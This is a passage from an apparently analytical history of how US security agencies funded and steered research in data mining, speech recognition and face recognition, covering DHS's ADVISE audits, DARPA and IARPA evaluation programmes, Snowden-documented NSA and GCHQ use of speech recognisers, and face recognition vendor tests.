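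The DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007) found that the intelligence office's pilot used the no-fly list, records of foreign students, and the names and birth dates of people stopped at the Canadian border. For a demonstration in July 2005, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) supplied extracts from up to eight sources, one of which covered citizens and permanent residents under investigation. The demonstration showed foreign students who had more than one driver's licence. Afterwards, neither ICE nor the directorate could confirm which of these sources the demonstration had used.

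For another demonstration, in June 2006, the directorate worked with Pacific Northwest and Livermore on a system to pick out unusual cargo, using 3.6 million shipping records from Customs and Border Protection. The directorate later erased the hard drives, so the DHS Privacy Office could not determine whether the records had named any individuals. The office concluded that several deployments had broken the rule on privacy assessments but had complied with the Privacy Act's separate requirement for public notice of the record systems they drew on.

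The directorate disputed much of this. Jay Cohen, its head, called ADVISE "little more than an empty framework to which data must be applied", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*, and denied that it had broken any privacy law. He also said the pilots had used the data only briefly and never to make decisions. The DHS Office of Inspector General replied that the pilots had used the data for one to two years and, at least once, to produce classified intelligence. Cohen's description of an empty framework is accurate for the software but not for the pilots, which contained data.

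The auditors also disagreed about a biodefence system at Livermore. The inspector general counted it as an ADVISE pilot that had run since 2004, and staff had seen personal information in it during a visit. The Privacy Office, relying on what the directorate told it, wrote that only a future version would use ADVISE. The inspector general's evidence on whether the system held personal data is better because it includes direct observation.

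GAO's earlier review found that none of the implementations it examined was fully operational. But the review excluded intelligence uses, so it did not cover the main pilot.

Poor compliance was common elsewhere too. GAO's *Data Mining* (2005), a closer inspection of selected efforts, reported that three of four agencies had prepared privacy assessments, but none of these met all the legal requirements.

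### Why ADVISE ended

The directorate suspended the pilots in March 2007, and the department abandoned the programme in September. A spokesman told the Associated Press that new commercial products offered similar functions and cost much less to maintain, according to Deseret News' *Data mining tool scrapped after concerns over privacy*.

ADVISE was suspended because of its privacy failures, but it would probably have ended without them. Its managers had said it would stop in 2008 unless another part of the department agreed to pay for it, and none had. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported an initial estimate of at least $1 million to install the system and about $400,000 a year to run it. Customs and Border Protection found it too expensive, and ICE wanted only the display software. The intelligence office preferred a commercial product and was interested in Riverglass, which was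 already used in Illinois and could search data without first copying it to a central location.

### What DHS asked universities to study

The department also paid universities for research through the Institute for Discrete Sciences, which it ran with several national laboratories under Livermore's leadership. In July 2006 the department chose Rutgers, Pittsburgh, Illinois and Southern California to work with the institute (Department of Homeland Security, 2006). The four universities shared $10.2 million, according to the USC Viterbi School of Engineering's *ISI Wins Share of $10.2 Million Homeland Security Effort* (2006). That is about 40 times the amount listed as research in ADVISE's budget.

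Government Technology reported that the topics included knowledge representation, natural language processing, information extraction from text, uncertainty measurement and high-performance computer design. The University of Pittsburgh received $2.4 million, with Cornell and Utah as partners. In the university's *Pitt Awarded $2.4 Million by U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, lead researcher Janyce Wiebe described the aim as identifying facts, beliefs and motivations in text, linking them across documents and tracking them over time.

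Better extraction of information from text was what the intelligence office's analysts had lacked. Pittsburgh's work on motivation also fits the department's plans. In the slides from about 2005, the department announced a new line of research on terrorists' motives and asked how an analyst could infer them from a network of people. This suggests that DHS had some say in the choice of topic. But the department's acting research chief praised the four teams for their "proven track record in information analysis", which suggests that it chose people who were already doing such work. The announcements do not show which of the teams' projects would have gone ahead without the money.

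The department more plausibly steered research in visualisation, because it set out to build a research community around it. According to the slides, Pacific Northwest was responsible for achieving "national leadership" in visual analytics, the use of interactive displays to reason about data. The laboratory was to set up regional centres, coordinate university programmes and help start commercial research.

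The university work outlasted ADVISE. According to the University of Illinois (2010), CCICADA, a data analysis centre, opened at Rutgers in December 2009 with a $30 million award from DHS. Purdue led a companion centre for visualisation. CCICADA lists Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, AT&T Labs and Nokia Bell Labs among its partners.

### The National Research Council's objection

By then the National Research Council had concluded, in a 2008 report on privacy and counter-terrorism, that one of the main aims of this kind of research, the automatic identification of terrorists, was neither feasible nor desirable. Its committee distinguished searches that start from a known suspect from searches for a suspicious pattern. It accepted that the first kind had a place in investigations but expected the second to produce many false alarms, even in well-run programmes.

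Data mining is harder to use against terrorism than against credit card fraud. Banks have records of many confirmed frauds, so software can learn what fraud looks like, and a false alarm usually leads only to a phone call. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so software has few examples to learn from, and a false alarm can put an innocent person under investigation. The committee saw pattern searches mainly as a way to help investigators decide where to look, and held that nobody should face arrest or lose any rights on the basis of a data mining result alone. It also recommended that researchers develop such programmes with synthetic data. The Privacy Office had given the directorate similar advice after ADVISE.

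The directorate had offered a possible reply a year earlier, when it told the Privacy Office that ADVISE drew no conclusions and that professional analysts interpreted the links it displayed. The committee's position allows for such a system. But human review does not make false alarms less frequent, and analysts still have to work through them.

### Reports to Congress and the AI inventory

The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 requires every agency that uses or develops data mining to report on it to Congress each year. Each report must describe the activity's goals, technology and data sources, assess how well it works, and explain its effects on privacy. Classified details may go in an annex that the public does not see.

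The act defines data mining much more narrowly than GAO did, covering only pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime. Agencies can therefore leave out projects like the Navy's data mining on ship parts, but they can also leave out any search that starts from a named person, which is how EELD was meant to work. ADVISE allowed both kinds of search, so whether an agency had to report it would depend on how analysts used it.

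DHS had taken advantage of loose definitions before. It planned an airline screening system, CAPPS II, that would have used commercial and government databases to assess the risk each passenger posed. The department nevertheless promised not to use data mining to profile or track citizens, according to the National Academies.

The reports can also arrive too late to be of much use. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2007) criticised the DHS Privacy Office for publishing its report on MATRIX, a system through which states shared police and driving records, long after the programme had closed. The act does not require agencies to state what they spent or which researchers they paid, so even a complete and timely report would contain little about the direction of research.

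The department's inventory of AI uses is similarly limited, because the December 2020 executive order that told civilian agencies to publish such lists every year exempted research and development, along with AI in national security systems. The Science and Technology Directorate's $759 million budget request for 2026 gives only an upper limit on its spending on AI research. Congress can learn from the inventory that border officers use a face matcher, but not whether DHS money led anyone to develop it.

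## Evaluation records and leaked documents: speech recognition and translation

Speech recognition is better documented than data mining. From the late 1980s DARPA made the teams it funded take the same tests, and many of the scores are public, along with the tasks and the names of the entrants. The scores don't show whether intelligence agencies went on to use the technology. The best evidence of that is in the secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

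### The common task method

By the 1980s speech recognition had a poor reputation with funders. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. An earlier report by a committee he led had virtually ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) reports that DARPA funded its speech programme in the early 1970s and then stopped for ten years.

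In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition that would let the agency measure what its funding produced. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, credits Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from NSA, with running the first one in 1987. The two entrants were Carnegie Mellon, whose system relied on hand-written rules about language, and the company BBN Technologies, which used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and which words probably produced those sounds. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won easily.

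Wayne may not have run that first contest. Interactive AI Magazine (2020) dates Wayne's arrival at DARPA to 1988, and a timeline in DARPA slides by Olive (2006) puts Sears in charge before Wayne. Either way, the common task method was well established long before September 2001. It works as follows:

1. The agency chooses a task, such as transcribing telephone calls, and one measure of success.
2. A data centre collects recordings and pays people to transcribe them. The teams receive most of this material to train their systems, and the rest stays hidden.
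3. On a set date, every team runs its system on the hidden recordings and submits the output.
4. A neutral party scores the output by rules that everyone knew beforehand.
5. The teams meet at a workshop, where each explains what it changed and how much that helped. The others adopt whatever worked, and the cycle starts again.

The method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud", according to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). It also restored funding. Church and Hestness (2019) wrote in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Church was active in the field then, so this is a participant's recollection, but it is consistent with the ten-year gap in funding.

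The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory formerly called the National Bureau of Standards, scored the systems. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which DARPA helped to found in 1992 and the University of Pennsylvania has hosted since, became responsible for the data. Two of its organisers wrote in 1993 that even the largest companies could not easily afford enough data. DARPA's grant required the consortium to become self-supporting, so it charges members a fee for each year's datasets. It has outlasted all the early programmes and now offers more than 900 datasets in 107 languages and dialects.

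Teams without DARPA contracts had good reason to take part because they got data, a public ranking and an explanation of the winners' methods. In 1994 Cambridge University's system had an error rate of only 7 per cent on a dictation test and beat 14 others, including entries from IBM and AT&T, according to the university engineering department's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*.

The tasks could look civilian. One that DARPA launched in 1988 involved asking a computer about airline flights (Language Industry Monitor, 1993). But Wayne (1991), in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, wrote that the purpose was to secure technology the Defense Department needed.

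The idea of shared tests also had sources outside DARPA. Church and Hestness point out that researchers on document search had used them since the 1960s. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online, which machine learning researchers came to share for testing their methods. Some form of benchmarking would probably have spread without DARPA, though speech researchers might have adopted it later and with different tasks.

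### Word error rate

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts three kinds of mistake: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). It then divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The example below comes from *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), a secret British document from the Snowden archive. The working group that wrote it included staff from the Security Service (MI5) and GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The group was testing BBN's speech recogniser, Byblos, on intercepted speech.

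| Spoken | great | o.k. | – | that | – | that's | that's | perfect | o.k. | well | listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | right | o.k. | but | that | is | that's | that's | perfect | o.k. | – | what |
| Error | S | | I | | I | | | | | D | S |

The speaker said nine words. Byblos made two substitutions, one deletion and two insertions, so the word error rate is 5/9, or 56 per cent. It got six of the nine words right, or 67 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because of the inserted words, and a system that inserts enough words can have an error rate above 100 per cent.

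The scoring gives every word equal weight. Writing "a" for "the" counts against a system as much as missing the name of a city, although the second mistake would matter far more to an intelligence analyst.

### Programmes after 2001

DARPA and IARPA ran five main programmes on speech and translation in the two decades after the attacks.

| Programme | Task | Languages | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
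| EARS | Transcribe telephone conversations and news broadcasts | English, Arabic, Mandarin | Word error rate |
| TIDES | Find, translate and summarise foreign-language news | Mainly Arabic and Chinese | Overlap with human translations |
| GALE | Transcribe, translate and extract what matters | Mainly Arabic and Chinese | Edits needed to correct a translation |
| Babel | Find keywords in recorded speech | Pashto, Tamil, Igbo and others | Missed keywords and false alarms |
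| MATERIAL | Answer English queries from foreign speech and text | Swahili and other less-studied languages | Missed documents and false alarms |

**EARS** (Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-Text) began in 2002. Recognisers then had error rates of 25 to 30 per cent on telephone conversations, and DARPA wanted to cut these to 5 or 6 per cent in five years. Nelson Morgan, who directed a research institute in Berkeley, called the goal "extremely ambitious" in Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*.

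Nextgov (2002) reported that voice technology had moved to a "fast track" after September 11. But DARPA's total language budget hardly changed between 2001 and 2003, so the attacks seem to have affected what the agency spent money on more than how much it spent.

Most of the new data for EARS came from volunteers, who received a small payment to phone a switchboard and talk to a stranger about a set topic, such as health, relationships or terrorism. IBM trained its 2004 system on 2,100 hours of speech, about ten times as much as before. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports an error rate of 16.1 per cent on the 2003 test, compared with 20.4 per cent for the best system in 2003, a reduction of about 21 per cent in one year. The comparison is fair because both figures come from the same test.

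Some of the improvement came from new methods and some from the extra data. The main new technique, fMPE, adjusted the acoustic measurements themselves so that the system would confuse fewer speech sounds. In one of IBM's systems it lowered the error rate from 20.6 to 19.2 per cent.

EARS ended after 2004, three years into the five that DARPA had planned. The error rate was still about three times the target.

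Wayne, who had returned to DARPA in 2001, managed **TIDES** (Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization) as well as EARS. In 2002 he described the two programmes in *Human Language Technology* as "exploiting human language to find out what is going on in the world", in support of Total Information Awareness.

Translation is harder to score than transcription because a sentence can have many good translations. TIDES relied on a measure called BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002. It checks how many of the words and short phrases in a machine's translation also occur in human translations of the same text. A good translation with unusual wording gets a low score, but a computer can calculate BLEU in seconds, so researchers could test every small change to their systems without waiting for human judges.

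**GALE** (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) followed in 2005. DARPA wanted software to "absorb, analyze and interpret huge volumes of speech and text in multiple languages", according to *DARPA taps BBN Technologies for language translation work* (Butterfield, 2005). BBN planned to combine transcription, translation and "distillation", the selection of useful information, into one process. Because speech recognition errors would carry over into the English translation, speech and translation researchers had to work on the same system. BBN and Cambridge worked together on GALE, and by Cambridge's account, IBM narrowly beat them in the latest evaluation before December 2009.

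The war in Iraq also appeared in test material. *New Measures of Effectiveness for Human Language Technology* (2005), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed judging translations by whether a reader could answer questions about the text. One of its Arabic examples dealt with the new Iraqi regime.

**Babel**, IARPA's programme of 2011 to 2016, changed the task. Teams had to build a search engine for recorded speech in a language for which little training data existed. NIST scored them by "term-weighted value", an average over all the keywords of

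1 − (share of occurrences missed + 999.9 × false-alarm rate)

The multiplier is large because a keyword could occur at almost any moment in a recording, so even a tiny false-alarm rate would give an analyst many wrong results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word occurs 10 times in ten hours of speech. The system finds 7 of them and gives 2 false alarms, so its miss rate is 0.3. NIST counts one possible false alarm for each second of speech, so the false-alarm rate is 2 in about 36,000, which the multiplier turns into a penalty of about 0.06. The score is 1 − 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.64. A perfect system scores 1, and one that returns nothing scores 0.

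**MATERIAL** (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language) added translation to search. Someone types a query in English, and the system has to find relevant speech and text in another language and summarise it in English. NIST also ran a smaller annual contest, open to anyone, on one part of the problem, which was document search in 2019 and speech recognition in 2020. IARPA and NIST described the purpose on LINGUIST List as "effective triage and analysis of large volumes of data". That is an intelligence agency's problem, but a researcher could enter for the data and the ranking.

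### How the tasks steered research

The choice of telephone conversations had the most lasting effect. People interrupt themselves and each other on the telephone, and the sound is poor, so a recogniser that handles dictation well can fail badly on calls. In 2015 IBM was still testing on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations that DARPA's evaluations had used for years. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gave two reasons: Switchboard was the largest public collection of truly conversational speech, and techniques that worked on it tended to work elsewhere. As late as 2019, *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019) used transcripts and scoring scripts from DARPA's EARS programme, which had closed 15 years earlier.

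But IBM would probably have studied conversation anyway. *Toward Domain-Independent Conversational Speech Recognition* (Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues, 2003) describes a system for IBM's own "Superhuman" project, which had an error rate of 32.0 per cent on a mixture of voicemail, two-person conversations and meetings. IBM evidently had commercial reasons to work on everyday speech, and DARPA concentrated the effort on telephone speech and supplied the data.

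However, Morgan wrote in a 2002 article that companies were reducing their support for speech research and that DARPA's support had declined in the late 1990s. If so, EARS paid for at least some work that nobody else would have funded. Morgan ran an institute that stood to gain from government grants, which is a reason to discount the complaint somewhat.

Working on Arabic and Mandarin changed the data more than the methods. Chen and colleagues stressed that their techniques were not specific to any language, and IBM readily applied them to Arabic news. A company with Arabic-speaking customers might have done the same, though perhaps not as early as 2004.

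Babel and MATERIAL are the strongest evidence that intelligence funding steered research. Pashto and Igbo offered companies far less revenue than English or Mandarin, and researchers who wanted a high-profile result had little reason to choose a language with hardly any transcribed speech. IARPA supplied the money, the recordings and the contest. The lack of data also affected the methods, because a team could not improve its score simply by training on another thousand hours of speech.

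US funding may also have biased speech recognisers towards American English. The British working group found that Byblos did much better on American English than on any other language, even when the training data came from real intercepts. The group could not explain the gap, but suggested that "decades of intensive research driven by US funding using US speech data" had tuned recognisers to the features of American English. This was a guess based on one experiment of the group's own and NSA's results. If it was right, DARPA's choice of data had affected the systems' design as well as their training.

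### Speech recognition at NSA and GCHQ

BBN's Byblos system connects DARPA's evaluations directly to surveillance. BBN took part in the evaluations throughout, and by December 2009 NSA had been running Byblos at its headquarters for at least ten years. NSA also paid for much of Byblos's development. GCHQ licensed the system in 2002, partly because it had done best in DARPA's trials but mostly because NSA already had it.

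NSA therefore had automatic transcription before the September 11 attacks and before EARS, but the scale changed afterwards. Thomas Drake, who worked at NSA until 2008, recalled a huge push after the attacks to make use of all the voice traffic the agency was collecting. "There weren't enough ears," Drake told Dan Froomkin, whose May 2015 article in The Intercept drew on the Snowden documents.

NSA introduced a keyword-search system called RHINEHART in 2004. It could check incoming calls against lists of words, or let analysts search months of past traffic. An internal memo from 2006 mentions searches for "detonator", "hydrogen peroxide" and "Baghdad". By then NSA was also introducing VoiceRT, first in Baghdad, which was meant to index a million recordings a day. NSA retired VoiceRT in 2011 and 2012 and planned to replace it by 2013 with a system, apparently called SPIRITFIRE, that would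 combine keyword search with transcripts of both sides of a conversation.

Froomkin's article does not identify the recogniser inside RHINEHART, so it can't establish that RHINEHART came out of DARPA's research. The timing also counts against EARS as the source, since EARS was still running when RHINEHART entered service. According to a 2011 memo, NSA's most mature speech-to-text tools were for Spanish, which was not one of the EARS languages. NSA had paid to have its own intercepts transcribed in a growing number of languages, and that work probably contributed more to its success with Spanish than EARS did.

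EViTAP, a tool described in a 2008 internal notice, is a better match for TIDES and GALE. It transcribed foreign television news and translated the transcripts into English. Its six languages included Arabic and Mandarin. But it did not monitor private calls.

The British tests show a wide gap between performance on public data and performance on intercepts. The working group compared three recognisers on 56 hours of intercepted speech, mostly in Northern Irish accents. After some tuning, the error rates were 60 per cent for BBN, 76 per cent for IBM and 101 per cent for SAIL, a company in Vienna. IBM had won DARPA's 2004 evaluation and had recently beaten BBN again, yet it did much worse than BBN in this test. BBN's lead developer attributed this to the work the agencies and BBN had done to make Byblos handle difficult data. The group cautioned that the IBM engineer who helped with the test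 was new to the field.

Training on the agency's own material improved results considerably. On one kind of American English that NSA monitored, models trained on public data did about 20 percentage points worse than on DARPA's tests. Training on transcripts of the target speech recovered about 13 of those points. Each transcribed hour cost around £1,500.

A poor recogniser could still be useful. GCHQ found that Byblos's unaided transcripts had no value. It then adjusted the software to expect strings of digits and used it on the calls of Caribbean drug runners. Byblos reliably detected when somebody was reading out a telephone number, although its word error rate, the measure DARPA had used to choose winners, was above 100 per cent. This result makes IARPA's later decision to score Babel on keyword search easier to understand, although no public evidence links that decision to GCHQ's experience.

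The working group was also unusually direct about NSA's influence on DARPA. It called DARPA's evaluations "the main driving force behind technology improvements in the field" and wrote that they ran "with significant steer from NSA". Wayne's earlier career at NSA fits this. Its members were writing in secret for colleagues who had to decide what to buy, so they had no obvious reason to flatter DARPA. They were not fully informed, however, since they believed that the evaluation results were not public, although IBM had published its own three years earlier. Their judgement is good evidence that NSA influenced DARPA's programme, but weaker evidence about what drove speech research as a whole, since companies that sold dictation software or call-centre systems had little to do with either agency.

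Domestic use is the largest gap in the record. According to the British document, NSA applied Byblos in English to "COMSEC monitoring", or communications security monitoring, which usually means checking whether government staff are giving away secrets on the telephone. Froomkin found extensive use of speech recognition in Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America, but could not tell from the documents how far NSA used it on conversations involving Americans. NSA did not answer detailed questions about this. David Medine, who chaired the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, would not say whether any programme had the capability.

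Once calls are searchable, a policy change is enough to extend the search to new people without new technology. "How would we ever know if they change the policy?" asked Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at Stanford, quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that DARPA's influence went far beyond speech. In their view, benchmarking prepared AI research for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and then helped it crowd out every other approach. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced the tests, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

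*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) starts with DARPA's early grants, which senior researchers remembered as "patient money". Rival schools at the time could not agree on what would count as progress. Benchmarks settled these disputes by scoring methods on accuracy alone, so a method got no credit for needing less data or being easier to understand. As the best scores became a condition for publishing in the leading venues, the safest choice for a researcher was to make a small improvement to the current best method. Neural networks began to get the best scores in 2012 and kept improving as they grew larger, which gave researchers strong reason to adopt them.

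Publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the number on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field became much smaller. Some researchers who had promoted evaluation later regretted its success. Church, who had helped to found a conference series for data-driven language research, wrote in 2011 that "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

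However, the same history complicates the argument, because researchers had both benchmarks and a wide choice of methods between 1987 and 2011. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and attribute it to the influence of theory and peer review, and to the shortage of data and computing power, which kept several methods competitive. Benchmarks alone therefore did not narrow the field for some 25 years. They did so only after something else had changed, and a count of papers cannot separate the effect of the benchmarks from the effect of a method that worked better.

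DARPA also tried to keep research from narrowing. EARS set aside part of its money for approaches that "radically depart" from existing algorithms, as Morgan described, and any that succeeded were meant to move into the main programme. The agency therefore seems to have had the same worry as the National Research Council, that shared evaluations had reduced the range of approaches.

Koch and Peterson list drawbacks of the narrowing in energy use, privacy and explainability, but concede that the field made its fastest progress this way. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts more weight on the progress and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Iranmanesh and co-authors (2026), who cite Koch and Peterson, also do not think benchmarking was a mistake, but ask what the field loses when it relies too heavily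 on this kind of evaluation.

### Search companies, chips and data

The rival explanation for the rise of deep learning is commercial. Google and Facebook had billions of users, whose activity gave them more data than any government programme had paid for. They also had the computers to process it and products that improved with every gain in accuracy. The chips came from the video game industry, and in 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors could train neural networks far faster than ordinary processors. Google set up its Google Brain laboratory in 2011, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in 2013.

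In *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, Alspector and Dietterich (2020) accept much of this despite their close ties to DARPA. They attribute the breakthrough to larger datasets, better algorithms and graphics processors. Alspector had started DARPA's Deep Learning programme in 2009, three years before neural networks won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, but the programme was not the source of the data or the processors.

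IBM's scores suggest that deep learning did more for speech recognition than EARS had done. IBM won the 2004 evaluation with an error rate of 15.2 per cent, and several years later the best systems still had error rates of around 14 per cent on Switchboard. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, by Saon, Kurata and colleagues, reports that with deep learning the rate fell to 8.0 per cent by 2015, then to 6.6 and 5.8 per cent. People have an error rate of about 5 per cent on the same Switchboard test. The 2004 test used different recordings, so its score is not strictly comparable, but progress clearly slowed after EARS and then resumed. The British working group did not foresee these gains from neural networks. In 2009 it expected progress to level off at close to 90 per cent accuracy, even on cooperative speakers.

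These improvements also relied on DARPA's earlier work. IBM measured them on conversations from DARPA's evaluations and trained its networks with the help of an older hidden Markov system. Liberman and Wayne go further and argue that ten DARPA programmes produced the core technology behind today's consumer speech and translation products, according to Interactive AI Magazine's summary. Both helped run those programmes. Their claim is most convincing for the 1980s and 1990s, when companies lacked data and DARPA's contests established the statistical approach, and much less so for the 2010s, when the companies had more speech than the Linguistic Data Consortium could ever collect.

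For English, then, EARS probably brought forward some progress that companies would have made within about a decade. This argument does not apply to languages with few paying customers, where companies had the smallest advantage in data.

Technology companies now lead speech recognition, as they do most of machine learning, and control of the research agenda has moved to them as well. "NIST no longer matters," Church told Koch and Peterson. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

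In November 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* put the best system's error rate at about 2 per cent on read speech and between 5 and 12 per cent on spontaneous speech, depending on the test. Slang and emotional speech still cause trouble. Modern systems can transcribe a recording hundreds of times faster than it plays, which removes the shortage of listeners that Drake described at NSA. DARPA wanted EARS to reach an error rate of 5 to 6 per cent by 2007, which is at the low end of the best system's current range for spontaneous speech.

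## Test programmes and datasets: face and video recognition

An intelligence agency paid for the first attempt to recognise faces by computer. In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, an American computer scientist, used a program to match a photograph of a suspect to a book of mugshots, at about 40 pictures an hour. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than 100 face datasets, quotes a description of the sponsor as an "undisclosed intelligence agency".

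Thirty years later researchers still had no common test, so they could not compare their results. Most used photographs of fewer than 50 people, and many reported accuracy above 95 per cent. In 1993 the Pentagon's counterdrug technology office started the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), which cost more than $6.5 million by the time it ended in 1998. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, the aim was to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff.

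Defense Department and police officials reviewed 24 proposals together and chose five teams. A separate group photographed 1,199 people in 15 sessions with the same equipment. Some returned more than a year after their first sitting, so researchers could study for the first time how a year's changes in appearance affected recognition. In the 1994 test, programs had to find a face in a gallery of 316 people. By 1996 they had to compare 3,323 images with 3,816 others.

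The winning teams at MIT, Rutgers and the University of Southern California had already built their own face databases, so they were in the field before FERET. The programme gave them a harder problem and a way to compare their results. The company Excalibur and several universities took the tests without FERET money, and more than 100 outside groups received the images. FERET is the most cited dataset in Raji and Fried's survey.

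### False matches and false non-matches

A face recognition program scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the system's owner sets. A false match links photographs of two different people, while a false non-match is a failure to link two photographs of the same person.

False match rate = false matches / comparisons of different people

False non-match rate = false non-matches / comparisons of the same person

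Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester runs a face recognition program on 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 1 million pairs of different people. The program misses 50 of the same-person pairs and wrongly accepts 100 of the others, so its false non-match rate is 5 per cent and its false match rate is 0.01 per cent. With a lower threshold, it might miss only 20 same-person pairs but wrongly accept 1,000 of the others, giving rates of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

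The false match rate and the false non-match rate are each close to meaningless alone, since a program that accepts everybody has no false non-matches. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) found that the two best systems recognised 82 per cent of true pairs at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, and 96 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent.

A false match rate of 0.01 per cent can be far too high for searching a large database, because comparing one photograph with those of a million strangers produces about 100 false matches. Developers now use much stricter thresholds. ROC (2025), an American company, reports how many true pairs its program misses at a false match rate of one in a million.

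### Visa photographs and people at a distance

The table lists the main US programmes. The Janus figures are targets that IARPA set in advance.

| Programme | Main funders | Images | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, 1993–1998 | Pentagon counterdrug office | Posed photographs | Finding the right person in a gallery |
| Human ID at a Distance, to 2004 | DARPA | Faces and walking people, often outdoors | Identifying people from up to 150 metres |
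| Vendor test, 2002 | DARPA, FBI, immigration and customs agencies | Mainly visa photographs | True matches at a fixed false match rate |
| Vendor test, 2006 | DHS, FBI, Director of National Intelligence | High-resolution photographs and 3D scans | At most 2% false non-matches at 0.1% false matches |
| Janus, from 2014 | IARPA | Photographs and video from the web | 85% of true matches, with false matches falling from 1% to 0.01% |

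The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technology, and NIST ran the 2002 vendor test partly for that reason. The State Department supplied 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people who had applied for visas in Mexico. Ten companies ran their systems on these or other images at a naval base in Virginia, under government supervision. DARPA planned to use the results to "direct face recognition research" and help design the border entry and exit system, according to the copy of its programme page in EFF's *Human ID at a Distance (HumanID)*.

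The best systems recognised 90 per cent of the visa applicants at a false match rate of 1 per cent. When the comparison photograph was taken outdoors, the recognition rate fell to about 50 per cent, even if both pictures were taken on the same day. Sunlight and shadow were evidently a research problem that could not be seen in tests on posed indoor portraits.

DARPA began Human ID at a Distance well before the September 11 attacks, although it later placed the programme in the office that ran Total Information Awareness. Route Fifty's *Agency aims to ID from afar* (1999) describes a plan to notice a distant person by build and walk, then confirm their identity from the face as they came closer. A group at the University of Maryland proposed to recognise faces only 70 to 120 pixels wide, because most existing methods assumed at least 100.

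The clearest evidence of steering comes from the programme's work on gait, the way a person walks. Computer scientists had studied gait since the early 1990s, but mostly indoors and with fewer than 30 people. *The HumanID Gait Challenge Problem*, by Sarkar, Phillips and colleagues, describes filming 122 volunteers outdoors in May and November 2001. People walked on grass and concrete, in different shoes, and with or without a briefcase. The researchers set 12 experiments and published a simple program as a baseline. It identified 78 per cent of people in the easiest experiment and 3 per cent in the hardest.

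Many existing methods had perfect scores on the old indoor datasets but did worse than the baseline on the new one in 2002. By the end of 2003, researchers had developed methods that beat the baseline. The team had intended this, and wrote that the experiments should be "effective at influencing the direction of gait research". Nixon (2004), a gait researcher at Southampton, agreed that the programme had especially influenced the move to much larger databases. Both groups took part in the programme, so they had some reason to think well of it, but the change in scores is stronger evidence than their opinions. No other funder seems likely to have paid to film people walking on grass with a briefcase.

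In 2003 DARPA gave Identix another $1 million to improve its commercial FaceIt software, according to Nextgov's *DOD buying into facial recognition* (2003). The contract was due to run until May 2004, several months after Congress closed Total Information Awareness.

Other security agencies then took over much of the cost of testing. The listed sponsors of the 2006 vendor test include DHS, the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence, but not DARPA. The method also survived because P. Jonathon Phillips took it from one agency to the next. He had designed the FERET tests at an Army laboratory, managed Human ID at a Distance for DARPA and directed NIST's vendor tests. Before the 2006 test, NIST released a large set of images for practice, which Phillips compared to homework before an exam (Jackson, 2007, *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*).

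The best programs missed 79 per cent of true matches in 1993, 54 per cent in 1997, 20 per cent in 2002 and 1 per cent in 2006, at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2007), who report these figures in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results*, call government tests "one key factor" in the improvement, though they were judging their own work. They also attribute part of the improvement to better cameras. The eyes in a typical photograph were 75 pixels apart in 2002, compared with 400 in the pictures that gave the 1 per cent result.

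### Faces from the web

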